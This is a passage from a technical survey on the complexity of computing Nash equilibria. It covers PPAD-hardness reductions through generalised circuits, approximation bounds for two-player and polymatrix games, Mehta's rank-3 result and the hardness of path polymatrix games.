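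Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani removed this limitation in *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard*. They shrink the coloured grid to a tiny square around the centre of the unit square and extend the boundary colours over the rest. They take a larger constant number of samples, use slightly different direction vectors, and multiply the average vector by 100 before clipping. If a colour is missing, the enlarged vector moves a point in the central square all the way to an edge of the unit square, a distance of almost 1/2.

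It is therefore PPAD-hard, for every constant ε below 1/2, to find a point that F moves by at most ε in each coordinate. The bound of 1/2 is the best possible, because every map from the unit square to itself moves the centre by at most 1/2 in each coordinate. Approximate fixed points are easy to find when ε is constant and the map stretches distances by at most a constant factor, but F can stretch them by an exponential factor, sending two points only about 2⁻ⁿ apart to different edges of the square.

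The construction also works if every gate must keep its output between 0 and 1, as a probability in a game must be, but the hardness result then has a smaller constant and holds for every ε below (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani use this version for games whose players form a path, while Mehta turns her own map into a two-player game of low rank.

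## Nash equilibrium in general games, and the accuracy at which it stays hard

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou turn the map F into a game by choosing payoffs that make the players' strategies satisfy F(x) = x in every equilibrium. The game has many players, each with two actions, 0 and 1. The probability that a player chooses action 1 represents a number between 0 and 1, and small groups of players called gadgets do arithmetic on these numbers.

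### Arithmetic with payoffs

Suppose players A and B play action 1 with probabilities a and b. An addition gadget needs two more players. C plays action 1 with probability c, which should equal a + b, and a helper H plays it with probability h. Their payoffs are:

| Player | Payoff for action 0 | Payoff for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 if C plays 1 (expected value c) | 1 for each of A and B who plays 1 (expected value a + b) |
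| C | 1 if H plays 0 (expected value 1 − h) | 1 if H plays 1 (expected value h) |

In an equilibrium, players use only actions with the highest expected payoff. If c were greater than a + b, H would always play 0. C would then always play 0 as well, so c would be 0, a contradiction. If c were less than a + b, H would always play 1. C would then always play 1 as well, so c would be 1. Therefore c = min{a + b, 1}. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, C plays 1 with probability 0.7, and H plays each action with probability 1/2, because otherwise C would prefer one action to the other.

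The gadget gives A and B no payoff, so it does not affect the inputs a and b, and other gadgets can use them too. Other operations come from changing H's payoffs. If action 1 gives H a payoff of α when A plays 1, regardless of what B plays, then c = αa. If action 1 gives H a payoff of 1 when A plays 1, and action 0 gives H a payoff of 1 for each of B and C who plays 1, then c = max{a − b, 0}.

A comparison needs only one player, who gets a payoff of 1 for playing 1 when B plays 1, and for playing 0 when A plays 1. This player always plays 1 if a < b and always plays 0 if a > b. If a = b, both actions are equally good and the player may play 1 with any probability, which is why the comparator in the previous section was brittle. In an approximate equilibrium, where players may use actions up to ε worse than the best one, the output can be anything whenever a and b differ by at most ε. Logic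 gates are also comparisons. OR compares a + b with 1/2, and AND compares it with 3/2.

Gadgets compute F(x) from the players who store x, and in the last step, copying gadgets make those same players store the result. This feedback loop is allowed because a game has no order of computation, and all the gadgets' conditions hold at once in an equilibrium. For example, suppose one player always prefers action 1 and so stores the number 1. A subtraction gadget computes 1 − x, and a scaling gadget halves it and makes the player who stores x store the result. This game has five players, and in its only equilibrium x = (1 − x)/2, so x = 1/3.

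Chen, Deng and Teng turned this idea into a separate problem in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. A generalised circuit is a network of nine types of arithmetic, comparison and logic gates that may contain cycles. The task is to give every variable a value so that each gate's condition holds to within an error of ε.

### From four players to two

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou built a game with many players from their three-dimensional grid, then compressed it into a game with four. Each of the four acts for a group of the original players who do not affect one another. Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon reduced the number of players to three, but the grouping method failed for two.

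Chen and Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. There had been reasons to hope that two-player games were easier than games with more players. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, whereas some three-player games with rational payoffs have only irrational ones. Linear programming also quickly solves two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

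Chen, Deng and Teng translate a generalised circuit directly into such a game. For a circuit with K variables, each player has 2K actions, arranged in K pairs. The basic game is generalised matching pennies, in which the column player pays the row player M = 2K³ if both choose actions from the same pair, and nobody pays otherwise.

In equilibrium, both players choose each pair with probability 1/K. If the row player used some pairs more than others, the column player would use only the pairs the row player used least. The row player would then have no reason to play the pairs it used most.

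The basic game fixes the total probability a player puts on each pair of actions, but not how the player divides it between the two, so the probability of the first row in a pair can store a variable between 0 and 1/K. The row player stores all K variables, and the column player's pairs act as the helpers. One player can replace A, B and C because H's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the three.

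The addition gadget needs only small bonuses:

- In the output variable's pair, the row player gets 1 extra for the first row against the first column, and for the second row against the second column.
- The column player gets 1 extra for the first column of that pair against the first row of either input's pair.
- The column player gets 1 extra for the second column of that pair against its first row.

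These are the payoffs of C and H from the table, so the output is the sum of the inputs, capped at about 1/K. Each variable is the output of at most one gate, so different gadgets never add bonuses to the same rows of the row player's matrix or the same columns of the column player's. The bonuses are also small enough that every pair's probability stays within 1/K³ of 1/K. For K = 100, M is two million, and each pair's probability is within a millionth of 0.01.

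In an approximate equilibrium, a player may put a little probability on a very bad action, which can spoil a small stored number. The proof therefore uses well-supported equilibria, where players never use an action that is more than ε worse than their best one. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ordinary equilibrium with error ε²/8 can be converted into a well-supported one with error ε by dropping every action that is at least ε/2 worse than the best and sharing out its probability among the remaining actions. The dropped actions have a total probability below ε/4 for each player, so removing them changes the payoffs very little.

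### The accuracy a planar grid demands

The planar grid has 2ⁿ points on each side, so neighbouring points are about 2⁻ⁿ apart in the unit square. If the gates' errors exceed this distance, the game cannot reliably extract the last bits of a coordinate. A direct reduction from the planar problem therefore gives hardness only for exponentially small ε, as did the original four-player proof.

This does not conflict with the result of Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani that it is already PPAD-hard to find a point that F moves by at most a constant. Their result allows error only in the final condition F(x) ≈ x and keeps the gates exact, whereas in an approximate equilibrium every gate may be wrong.

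Hardness for exponentially small ε does not rule out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. Such an algorithm would be fast at an accuracy of one in a thousand. To rule it out, Chen, Deng and Teng needed a source problem with short coordinates. They embedded the planar instance in a grid with eight points on each side, so that each coordinate has only three bits, and used many dimensions to make up for the short sides.

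### Folding the grid

A d-dimensional grid has d + 1 colours. The colour of a boundary point is the largest i for which its i-th coordinate is 0, or 0 if none of its coordinates is 0. For d = 2 this is the boundary rule of 2D-Brouwer. A solution is a set of d + 1 points from one unit cube that together have all d + 1 colours. Using the whole cube as the solution would be impractical, because it has 2ᵈ corners to check.

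Three transformations lead from the plane to this grid:

1. L¹ lengthens one side. The new points away from the boundary get colour 0, and no solution appears among them.
2. L² adds a dimension. The old grid becomes layer 1, the whole of layer 0 gets the new colour, and the higher layers get colour 0 away from the boundary. A solution must include the new colour, so it lies between layers 0 and 1. Its points in layer 1 then reveal a solution of the old grid.
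3. L³ adds a dimension and folds a long side into it like a snake.

Here is how L³ folds a side with 14 points, numbered 0 to 13, into a rectangle of 8 by 7. The new dimension runs upwards, and dots mark points outside the snake:

```
 .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 0  1  2  3  4  5  .  .
 .  .  .  .  .  5  .  .
 .  .  8  7  6  5  .  .
 .  .  8  .  .  .  .  .
 .  .  8  9 10 11 12 13
 .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
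```

Each number stands for a slice of the old grid, with its colours unchanged. The slices at the two turns each appear three times. Away from the boundary, points on one side of the snake get the new colour and those on the other side get colour 0. The horizontal stretches are two rows apart, so no unit cube touches more than one of them. All the colours can therefore meet only where the old colours already met, and reversing the fold recovers a solution of the old grid.

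L³ shortens a side from a(2b + 1) + 5 points to a + 5 and adds a dimension with 4b + 3 points. The diagram has a = 3 and b = 1. When b = 1, each fold cuts the side to about a third of its length and adds a dimension with seven points, which L¹ extends to eight points.

For a planar grid with 2¹⁰⁰ points on each side, 63 such folds reduce one side to eight points. Reducing both sides takes 126 folds, so the final grid has 128 dimensions. In general, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of bits in the original coordinates. In the paper's notation, the target has ⌈n/3⌉ dimensions and about 2ⁿ points.

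The colouring circuit also stays small, because each transformation adds only a polynomial number of gates. If each transformation doubled the circuit instead, it would grow to 2¹²⁶ times its original size.

The diagonal samples from the previous section turn this colouring into a generalised circuit. Only three bits have to be extracted from each coordinate, so an error of 1/K³ per gate is small enough. The errors still have to shrink as the instance grows, partly because the direction vectors come closer to cancelling in high dimensions. When one colour is missing, the largest coordinate of the remaining vectors' weighted average can be as small as 1/(2d − 1) in absolute value, which is 1/3 in the plane but 1/255 in 128 dimensions.

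With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reduction proves hardness for ε = 2/N¹², where N is the number of actions per player. Padding the game with extra actions increases its size without changing ε. So for every constant c > 0, finding an n⁻ᶜ-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player is PPAD-complete. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme therefore exists only if every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

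Chen, Deng and Teng also conclude from this result that no algorithm for two-player games, including Lemke–Howson, takes polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to any input, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Many had hoped that Lemke–Howson would, because Spielman and Teng had shown that a version of the simplex algorithm for linear programming does, even though simplex can take exponential time without the noise. The conclusion follows because an equilibrium of a slightly perturbed game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so an algorithm that is fast on perturbed games would quickly find approximate equilibria of all games.

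### Constant accuracy with two players

For a constant ε such as 0.01, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is probably not PPAD-hard. Roughgarden explains why in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that there is always an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a short list of actions, possibly with repetitions, whose length is proportional to (log n)/ε². Trying all such lists takes n^(O((log n)/ε²)) time. For constant ε this is quasi-polynomial, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. If the problem were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

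The most one can expect is therefore a quasi-polynomial lower bound, which Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in a game with n actions takes n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) time. The hypothesis states that solving End-of-Line with circuits of description length m takes 2ᵐ time, up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent. The reduction turns such an instance into a game with n ≈ 2^√m actions, so n^(log n) ≈ (2^√m)^√m = 2ᵐ.

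Rubinstein reduces directly from End-of-Line rather than from a coloured grid. He encodes the graph in a continuous map whose number of dimensions grows with m. The number must grow because, in a fixed number of dimensions, it is easy to find an approximate fixed point at constant accuracy if the map stretches distances by at most a constant factor. He also uses methods from the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which a verifier can check by reading only a few random places.

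The assumption is stronger than assuming that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the hypothesis it is modelled on is now in doubt. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported algorithms for a version of SAT that would refute the original exponential time hypothesis. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that these algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent. The hypothesis for PPAD already allows such savings, so the reported algorithms do not directly contradict it.

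Rubinstein's theorem does not give a usable value of ε, so a wide gap remains between the hardness result and the best algorithms. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, find ε-approximate equilibria in polynomial time for any ε above about 0.3095, improving on the previous record of just over 1/3. For symmetric games, in which both players face the same payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) improves this to any ε above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

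With more players, the best known guarantees weaken toward the trivial value of 1. Deng and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable under the same hypothesis. For every constant ε below 1, there is a constant number of players at which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

The proof turns a two-player game into one with many players, each of whom chooses a sequence of t action pairs from the original game. A filter runs for t rounds, one for each place in the sequence, and reduces the weight of sequences whose current pair scores badly. A player gets 1 if their sequence keeps its full weight throughout, and 0 otherwise. The filter removes a fixed share of the total weight in every round, so the average payoff is close to 0 when t is large. If the decoding step failed to find an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player could switch to a sequence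 that earns almost 1. In an ε-approximate equilibrium with ε < 1, the players cannot all gain this much by switching, so the decoding succeeds.

### Pure-Circuit

The quasi-polynomial algorithm does not apply to games with many players and a short description, so these can be PPAD-hard at constant accuracy. One example is a polymatrix game, where each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The addition gadget has this form. Rubinstein proved that generalised circuits and polymatrix games are PPAD-hard for some constant ε, but the ε his proof would give is extremely small.

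In *Pure-Circuit*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) obtained much larger constants by requiring as little as possible of each gate. Each variable in a Pure-Circuit instance is 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ carries no information. A NOT gate must negate an input of 0 or 1, but may output any value if its input is ⊥. An OR gate must output 1 if at least one input is 1, even if the other is ⊥, and 0 if both are 0.

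With these gates alone, setting every variable to ⊥ would be a solution. A third gate, PURIFY, prevents this. It has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it, and if the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1. As in a generalised circuit, the gates may form cycles, and the task is to find an assignment that satisfies every gate.

The hardness proof reduces from StrongSperner, a high-dimensional version of Sperner's problem. The circuit stores each coordinate of a point x in unary, as the number of its variables equal to 1. The proof therefore can't reduce directly from the problem on the planar grid, where a coordinate can be as large as 2ⁿ and would need about 2ⁿ variables.

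Some variables of x may be ⊥, so the circuit makes many copies of x with a tree of PURIFY gates. Each gate outputs at most one ⊥ and copies bits exactly, so at most one copy of each variable is ⊥, however large the tree. For example, ⊥ may become 0 and ⊥, and at the next level 0, 0, 1 and ⊥. Most copies of x therefore contain only bits, just as most diagonal samples are well positioned. The circuit computes the labels of all the copies and feeds them back, which changes x unless it is already close to a solution.

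The three gates are easy to build from other components. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a version of PURIFY that uses six gates of a generalised circuit. If the gates are exact and the input is u, they compute:

1. r = 1 − u and s = min{2u, 1};
2. a, which is 1 if u < r and 0 if u > r;
3. d = min{r + a, 1};
4. the first output, which is 1 if a < s and 0 if a > s;
5. the second output, which is 1 if d < u and 0 if d > u.

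For u = 0, the gates give r = 1, s = 0, a = 1 and d = 1, so both outputs are 0. For u = 1, they give r = 0, s = 1, a = 0 and d = 0, so both outputs are 1. The difficult input is u = 1/2, where the first comparison is a tie, so a can take any value, but s is 1. The first output is then 1 unless a = 1, in which case d = 1 and the second output is 0. At least one output is therefore a bit, even though the comparator is unreliable.

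*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that this construction tolerates any constant error ε below 1/6 at each gate. The generalised circuit problem is therefore PPAD-complete for every such ε. Deligkas and colleagues had previously proved this up to 1/10. The 2026 paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε of at least 1/6. At ε = 1/6, the algorithm starts with nothing decided, uses the gates to fill in information gradually, and gives each variable the value 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 5/6.

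Larger errors needed a separate argument, because raising ε does not always make the problem easier. If ε = 1/6, a NOT gate with input 0.18 may output 0.5, because 0.18 does not count as 0. If ε = 0.2, that input counts as 0, so the gate must output at least 0.8.

Pure-Circuit gives better results for games when the reduction skips generalised circuits. Deligkas and colleagues calculate that their own bound of 1/10 would have led to a constant of only 0.05 for well-supported equilibria of polymatrix games, whereas the direct reduction gives 1/3. (It also gives a tight bound of 1/6 for threshold games, which reappear in cake cutting.) By late 2026 these were the best constants:

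| Problem | Hard for | Polynomial-time algorithm for |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised circuits | every ε < 1/6 | every ε ≥ 1/6 |
| Polymatrix games with two actions, well-supported equilibria | every ε < 1/3 | ε = 1/3 |
| Polymatrix games with two actions, ordinary approximate equilibria | every ε < 0.088 | ε = 0.191 |
| Graphical games with two actions | every ε < 1/2 | ε = 1/2 |
| Two-player games | some unspecified ε (quasi-polynomial time, under ETH for PPAD) | every ε above about 0.3095 |

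In a graphical game, a player's payoff can depend on the neighbours' actions in any way, not only as a sum with one term per neighbour. According to *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), polymatrix games also remain hard for every ε below 1/12 when each player has at most three neighbours.

All these results require every gate or player to meet the error bound. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that generalised circuits stay PPAD-hard for some constant ε even if a constant fraction δ of the gates may fail completely. They called this "PCP for PPAD", and asked for a reduction whose output is only slightly longer than its input. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* describes how they derived a quasi-polynomial lower bound for games from the conjecture, using "birthday repetition". In this technique, each player answers for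 about √m of m variables at once, so that two random selections are likely to overlap, as in the birthday paradox. Rubinstein later found a proof that did not need the conjecture.

OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. The fraction of failing gates cannot be very large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos solve the problem in polynomial time for every constant ε > 0 and δ > 1/5. They remove a small share of the variables so that only short cycles remain, then solve each remaining part by exhaustive search.

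## Games with low rank or a path structure

Chen, Deng and Teng folded the planar grid into a grid with many dimensions to prove that approximate equilibria are hard to compute. For exact equilibria, it is better to stay in the plane, because reducing from a problem with only two variables produces very simple games. These include two-player games that are almost zero-sum, and games whose players are arranged in a line and interact only with their immediate neighbours.

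### The rank of a game

The rank of a two-player game with payoff matrices A and B is the rank of the matrix A + B. A matrix has rank 1 if its entries have the form aᵢbⱼ and are not all zero, and rank r if it is the sum of r such matrices but no fewer. Kannan and Theobald introduced this measure in 2005. Games of rank 0 are the zero-sum games, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. (A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.)

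Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, give an example of a rank-1 game. A seller chooses a quality aᵢ and a buyer chooses a quantity bⱼ. The buyer pays the price to the seller, so it cancels when their payoffs are added. If quality costs the seller αaᵢbⱼ and is worth βaᵢbⱼ to the buyer, the payoffs sum to (β − α)aᵢbⱼ.

Rank-1 games also have a polynomial-time algorithm, which first appeared in *Rank-1 Bi-matrix Games* (2010). In these games, A + B has entries aᵢbⱼ, so the column player's payoff is −A plus a bonus of aᵢbⱼ. When the row player uses the mixed strategy x, the expected bonus for column j is (xᵀa)bⱼ, which depends on x only through xᵀa. The algorithm replaces xᵀa with a fixed parameter λ. The bonus λbⱼ is the same for every row, so subtracting it from the row player's payoffs in column j does not change which rows are best. The result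 is a zero-sum game, which a linear program can solve. Its equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original game if xᵀa = λ.

This is a fixed-point problem with one variable, so binary search works. Adsul and colleagues illustrate their results with this game, in which a = (2, −1) and b = (1, −1):

```
 row player      column player      sum

  1   0            1  −2            2  −2
  0   1           −1   0           −1   1
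```

The number xᵀa is always between −1 and 2. At the midpoint λ = 0.5, the row player's equilibrium strategy is the first row, so xᵀa = 2. This is greater than λ, so the search keeps the upper half. For all larger λ the row player still plays the first row, so λ = 2 is a solution, and in the corresponding equilibrium both players choose their first action. The game has two more equilibria, at λ = −1 and λ = −1/4, which the search does not find. A rank-1 game can have exponentially many equilibria.

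The same substitution turns a game of rank r into a family of games of rank r − 1. But when r = 2, these rank-1 games may have several separate equilibria for the same λ, so the half that the search keeps may contain no solution.

### From max gates to a linear program

Mehta proved in 2014 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games of rank 3 or higher. Her reduction starts with the piecewise-linear circuit she built from the planar colouring. The method works for any number k of inputs λ₁, …, λₖ, and the planar problem has k = 2.

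Additions and multiplications by constants only produce linear expressions, so only the max gates need variables of their own. Since max{a, b} = a + max{0, b − a}, every max gate can have the form x = max{0, R}, where R is a linear expression in the inputs and the outputs of earlier max gates. This is equivalent to three conditions:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ R, x(x − R) = 0.

For example, if R = 0.7, the two inequalities allow every x ≥ 0.7, and the equation leaves only x = 0.7. If R = −0.2, the inequalities allow every x ≥ 0, and the equation leaves only x = 0. A condition that requires one of two inequalities to hold with equality is called a complementarity condition.

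A linear program can contain the inequalities but not the equation, which multiplies variables. Mehta enforces the equation by minimising a weighted sum of the x's, with the inputs λ as fixed parameters. Equal weights do not always work. Suppose x₁ = max{0, λ} and x₂ = max{0, 1 − 3x₁}. For λ = 0 the gates give x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which sum to 1. But x₁ = 1/3 and x₂ = 0 also satisfy the inequalities and sum to only 1/3, so the program would make x₁ too large because this reduces x₂ by more.

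So Mehta works backwards from the last gate, giving each gate a weight large enough to outweigh any decrease that a wrong output there could cause in the later terms of the objective. In this example the weights are 4 and 1, and the objective value is 1 at the correct solution and 4/3 at the false one. The weights may be exponentially large, but they have only polynomially many digits. With these weights, the program has exactly one optimal solution for every λ, namely the correct outputs of all the max gates.

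### From the linear program to a game

Every linear program with variables xᵢ has a dual, a second program with one variable yᵢ for each constraint of the first. A pair of solutions is optimal exactly when both satisfy their constraints and two complementarity conditions hold: yᵢ is positive only if the i-th constraint of the first program holds with equality, and xᵢ is positive only if the i-th constraint of the dual holds with equality.

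At a fixed point, each input λₗ equals the corresponding output of the circuit, which is one of the x's. Mehta replaces λₗ with that variable, so no parameters remain. The result is a linear complementarity problem, a list of linear inequalities in which at least one inequality in each of certain pairs must hold with equality.

The conditions for a Nash equilibrium have the same form, since each action either has probability zero or earns the highest available payoff. Mehta can therefore read the x's as the row player's probabilities and the y's as the column player's, up to scaling. Each player also gets one extra action, which supplies the constants in the inequalities. After rescaling the variables so that all weights are 1, let H be the matrix of the program's constraints. The payoff matrices are

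```
 row player:      Hᵀ                     0
                  0                      1

 column player:  −Hᵀ + (feedback)        0
                  constants              1
```

A linear program and its dual use the same matrix, so Hᵀ and −Hᵀ cancel in A + B. Replacing each λₗ with an output creates the feedback and puts the coefficients of λₗ into a single row, the one for that output. The extra actions contribute one more row. So A + B has at most k + 1 nonzero rows, and therefore rank at most k + 1. For example, a planar circuit with a thousand max gates becomes a game with 1,001 actions per player that is zero-sum except in three rows.

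The smallest case is the equation λ = (1 − λ)/2, which the previous section solved with a game of five players. To keep outputs between 0 and 1, Mehta adds two max gates for each of them. Here they are x₁ = max{0, (1 + λ)/2} and x₂ = max{0, 1 − x₁}, and x₂ is the output. Their weights are 2 and 1, and the construction gives this game:

```
 row player         column player        sum

 1/2  1/2   0       −1/2  −1/2   0        0    0    0
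  0    1    0        1/2   −1    0       1/2   0    0
  0    0    1        3/2    2    1       3/2   2    2
```

In equilibrium the row player uses the probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8, and the column player uses 1/3 for each column. Every row then gives the row player 1/3 and every column gives the column player 3/8, so neither can gain by changing strategy. The equilibrium decodes to λ = (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3, the row player's second probability divided by the third. The sum has two non-zero rows and rank 2, as expected for k = 1.

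In general, the row player's equilibrium strategies correspond one-to-one to the fixed points. Kontogiannis and colleagues also draw paths on a planar grid to construct a two-player game, and they track the index of each equilibrium, which is +1 for the end of a path and −1 for the start. Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is PPADS-complete, even if the game is guaranteed to be non-degenerate, which rules out certain ties between actions.

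### Why gadgets give high rank

The game that Chen, Deng and Teng built from gadgets also starts from a zero-sum game, generalised matching pennies, but each gadget adds its own bonuses. In an addition gadget, the second row of the output's pair contains a single bonus, in a column of the same pair. These rows are linearly independent, so the rank is at least the number of addition gates.

The linear program is needed only to keep the rank low. Once the outputs replace the λ's, the complementarity conditions of the max gates are already a linear complementarity problem, and Mehta also turns them directly into a game. She first obtains a symmetric game with a matrix S, where the problem is to find a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. An earlier result by McLennan and Tourky converts this into an ordinary game in which the row player has the payoffs S and the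 column player gets 1 for choosing the same action as the row player and 0 otherwise. This gives a shorter proof that two-player games are PPAD-hard, but the rank is high because there is no dual to cancel S.

### Exact and approximate equilibria come apart

Kannan and Theobald had already given a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for games of constant rank. For n actions per player, rank k and payoffs with L bits, it takes (L/ε)ᵏ steps times a polynomial in n, up to a constant factor. Mehta's theorem therefore gave the first PPAD-hard problem known to have such a scheme. This was a surprise because earlier PPAD-hardness proofs for games and markets had all ruled one out, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

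The two results are compatible because a direct reduction from the planar grid needs exponentially small errors. In a rank-3 game, the factor (1/ε)³ is a billion for ε = 0.001 but 2³⁰⁰ for ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Folding the grid, as in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, also does not make approximation hard at constant rank, because it shortens the coordinates but increases the dimension k. A grid with 128 dimensions would give rank 129 in Mehta's construction, and the approximation scheme's running time is exponential in the rank.

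Low rank is unusual in this respect. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) restricts the entries of the payoff matrices instead. It shows that in games where almost all payoffs are 0 and the others are 1, 2 or 8, even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially.

A high-rank game is not necessarily hard. Adding 1 to all of one player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged but turns a zero-sum game into a game of rank 1. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019) describes a class of higher-rank games that are equivalent to rank-1 games after rescaling and shifting payoffs, and shows how to find the rank-1 version in polynomial time.

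### The case of rank 2

Neither the algorithm for rank 1 nor Mehta's theorem covers rank-2 games. Mehta left their complexity open, and *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) still listed hardness only from rank 3. Adsul and colleagues mention a claim that rank-2 games are also PPAD-hard, but they cite only a 2019 personal communication from Chen and Paparas. No written proof seems to have appeared, so the question is best treated as open.

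Reducing from the one-variable problem would not help, because that problem is easy. A proof along Mehta's lines would have to do without the row that the constants occupy. She points out that it would be enough to turn any fixed-point problem defined by a linear program with k parameters into a game of rank k rather than k + 1.

The gap between the ranks known to be easy and those known to be hard is wider for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games. The standard conversion from ordinary to symmetric games doubles the rank, so Mehta's theorem gives hardness from rank 6 upward. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for ranks 0 and 1, and her paper leaves ranks 2 to 5 unresolved.

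### Laying a circuit along a path

In a polymatrix game, the interaction graph shows which players play against each other. The earlier hardness proofs for these games use one player per gate and produce interaction graphs with cycles. Researchers hoped that games on trees, which have no cycles, would be easy to solve. Littman, Kearns and Singh published a polynomial-time algorithm for trees with two actions per player. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg later found that it does not work and that the natural repair takes exponential time.

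*Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* showed that finding an equilibrium remains hard on a path once players have enough actions. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani use one player for each layer of the circuit instead of one for each gate. Each player's mixed strategy stores all the values in its layer, and the next player on the path stores the values computed from them. Each value uses two actions, so the number of actions per player stays constant only if the number of values per layer does.

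Mehta's circuit is too wide for this, because it extracts 2n bits and then uses them all. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani pack the bits into one number, so that 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. To use a bit, the circuit unpacks it, and after each logic gate it packs the result back into the same number. It also processes the sample points one after another instead of side by side. At any time it needs only eight values:

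- the two coordinates of the current sample point;
- the two coordinates of the output, to which each sample adds its share;
- the packed number with all the bits;
- three temporary values.

A poorly positioned sample can make the packed number meaningless, but every gate still gives a result between 0 and 1, so the averaging argument works as before.

The last step is to make the output equal the input. The output and input are at opposite ends of the path, and connecting the two end players directly would create a cycle. Each layer therefore stores two more values, copied from the next layer, to carry the output back to the start. Two are enough because the map has only two coordinates. A game allows this copying even though it runs against the order of the computation.

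Each player therefore stores ten values and has 20 actions. By the same count, a map with d coordinates would need 3d + 4 values, so a three-dimensional map would give each player 26 actions.

A constraint player between every two neighbouring layers acts as the helper in the usual gadgets for all ten values. Each layer player and constraint player also has a private opponent, who wins a large amount M from them whenever both choose the same pair of actions. As in generalised matching pennies, this gives each pair probability 1/10 in equilibrium, so the stored values lie between 0 and 0.1. This works if M is more than 40 times the largest payoff in the other games.

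The resulting graph is a caterpillar, a path with one extra player attached to each vertex. To obtain a plain path, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani merge each player on the path with the private opponent of the next one. The merged player chooses an action for each role, so it has 20 × 20 = 400 actions. All the old interactions now take place between neighbours. The merged player's payoff is the sum of the two roles' payoffs, so reading off the two choices separately turns an equilibrium of the new game into an equilibrium of the old one.

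### Thickening the boundary

The same paper proves the result from an earlier section that approximate fixed points of planar circuits are hard to find even when the allowed error is constant. Mehta's boundary is too thin for this proof, because a point that is not near a solution has to move a constant distance, and there may be no room for such a move close to the edge of the unit square. Clipping would stop the point at the edge, making it look like an approximate fixed point.

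Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani therefore extend the boundary colours into a border of constant width w, so that every point of the shrunken grid in the middle can move by w in any direction. Even with w = 0.49, which leaves a central square with sides of length 0.02, just six more bits per coordinate make the new grid fine enough.

The choice of direction vectors also affects how much error the proof can tolerate. When a colour is missing, any weighted average of the remaining usual vectors has a coordinate of at least 1/3 in absolute value. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani raise this minimum to √2 − 1, about 0.414, by using (−1, 1 − √2), (1, 1 − √2) and (0, 1) for colours 0, 1 and 2. The point then moves by almost 0.414w in some coordinate. Since w can be anything below 1/2, this gives the bound of about 0.207 for circuits whose gates all stay between 0 and 1, as the game requires. The usual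 vectors would give only 1/6.

The constant does not carry over to approximate equilibria, where every gate may be slightly wrong. Ortiz and Irfan had given a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for tree polymatrix games with a constant number of actions. So trees are a second case, after constant rank, in which exact equilibria are PPAD-hard to find but approximate ones are not.

Cycles make approximation harder. On general graphs, approximation is PPAD-hard at a small constant error even when each player has only two actions. The best known error guarantee in polynomial time there was 1/5 until Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos improved it slightly.

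### How many actions are needed

The 2020 conference version of the paper covered only trees. A reviewer then pointed out that the result for caterpillars implies one for paths, and the revised version includes it, along with the tight bound of 1/2 for fixed points. No later work seems to have reduced the numbers of actions. For exact equilibria, the situation is as follows:

| Interaction graph | Actions per player | Complexity |
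|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | polynomial time |
| Path | 3 to 399 | open |
| Path | 400 or more | PPAD-complete |
| Tree | 2 to 19 | open |
| Tree | 20 or more | PPAD-complete |

Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg gave the algorithm for two actions on a path, which also works on cycles. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani expect that settling the case of two-action trees, or of paths with slightly more than two actions, will require new techniques.

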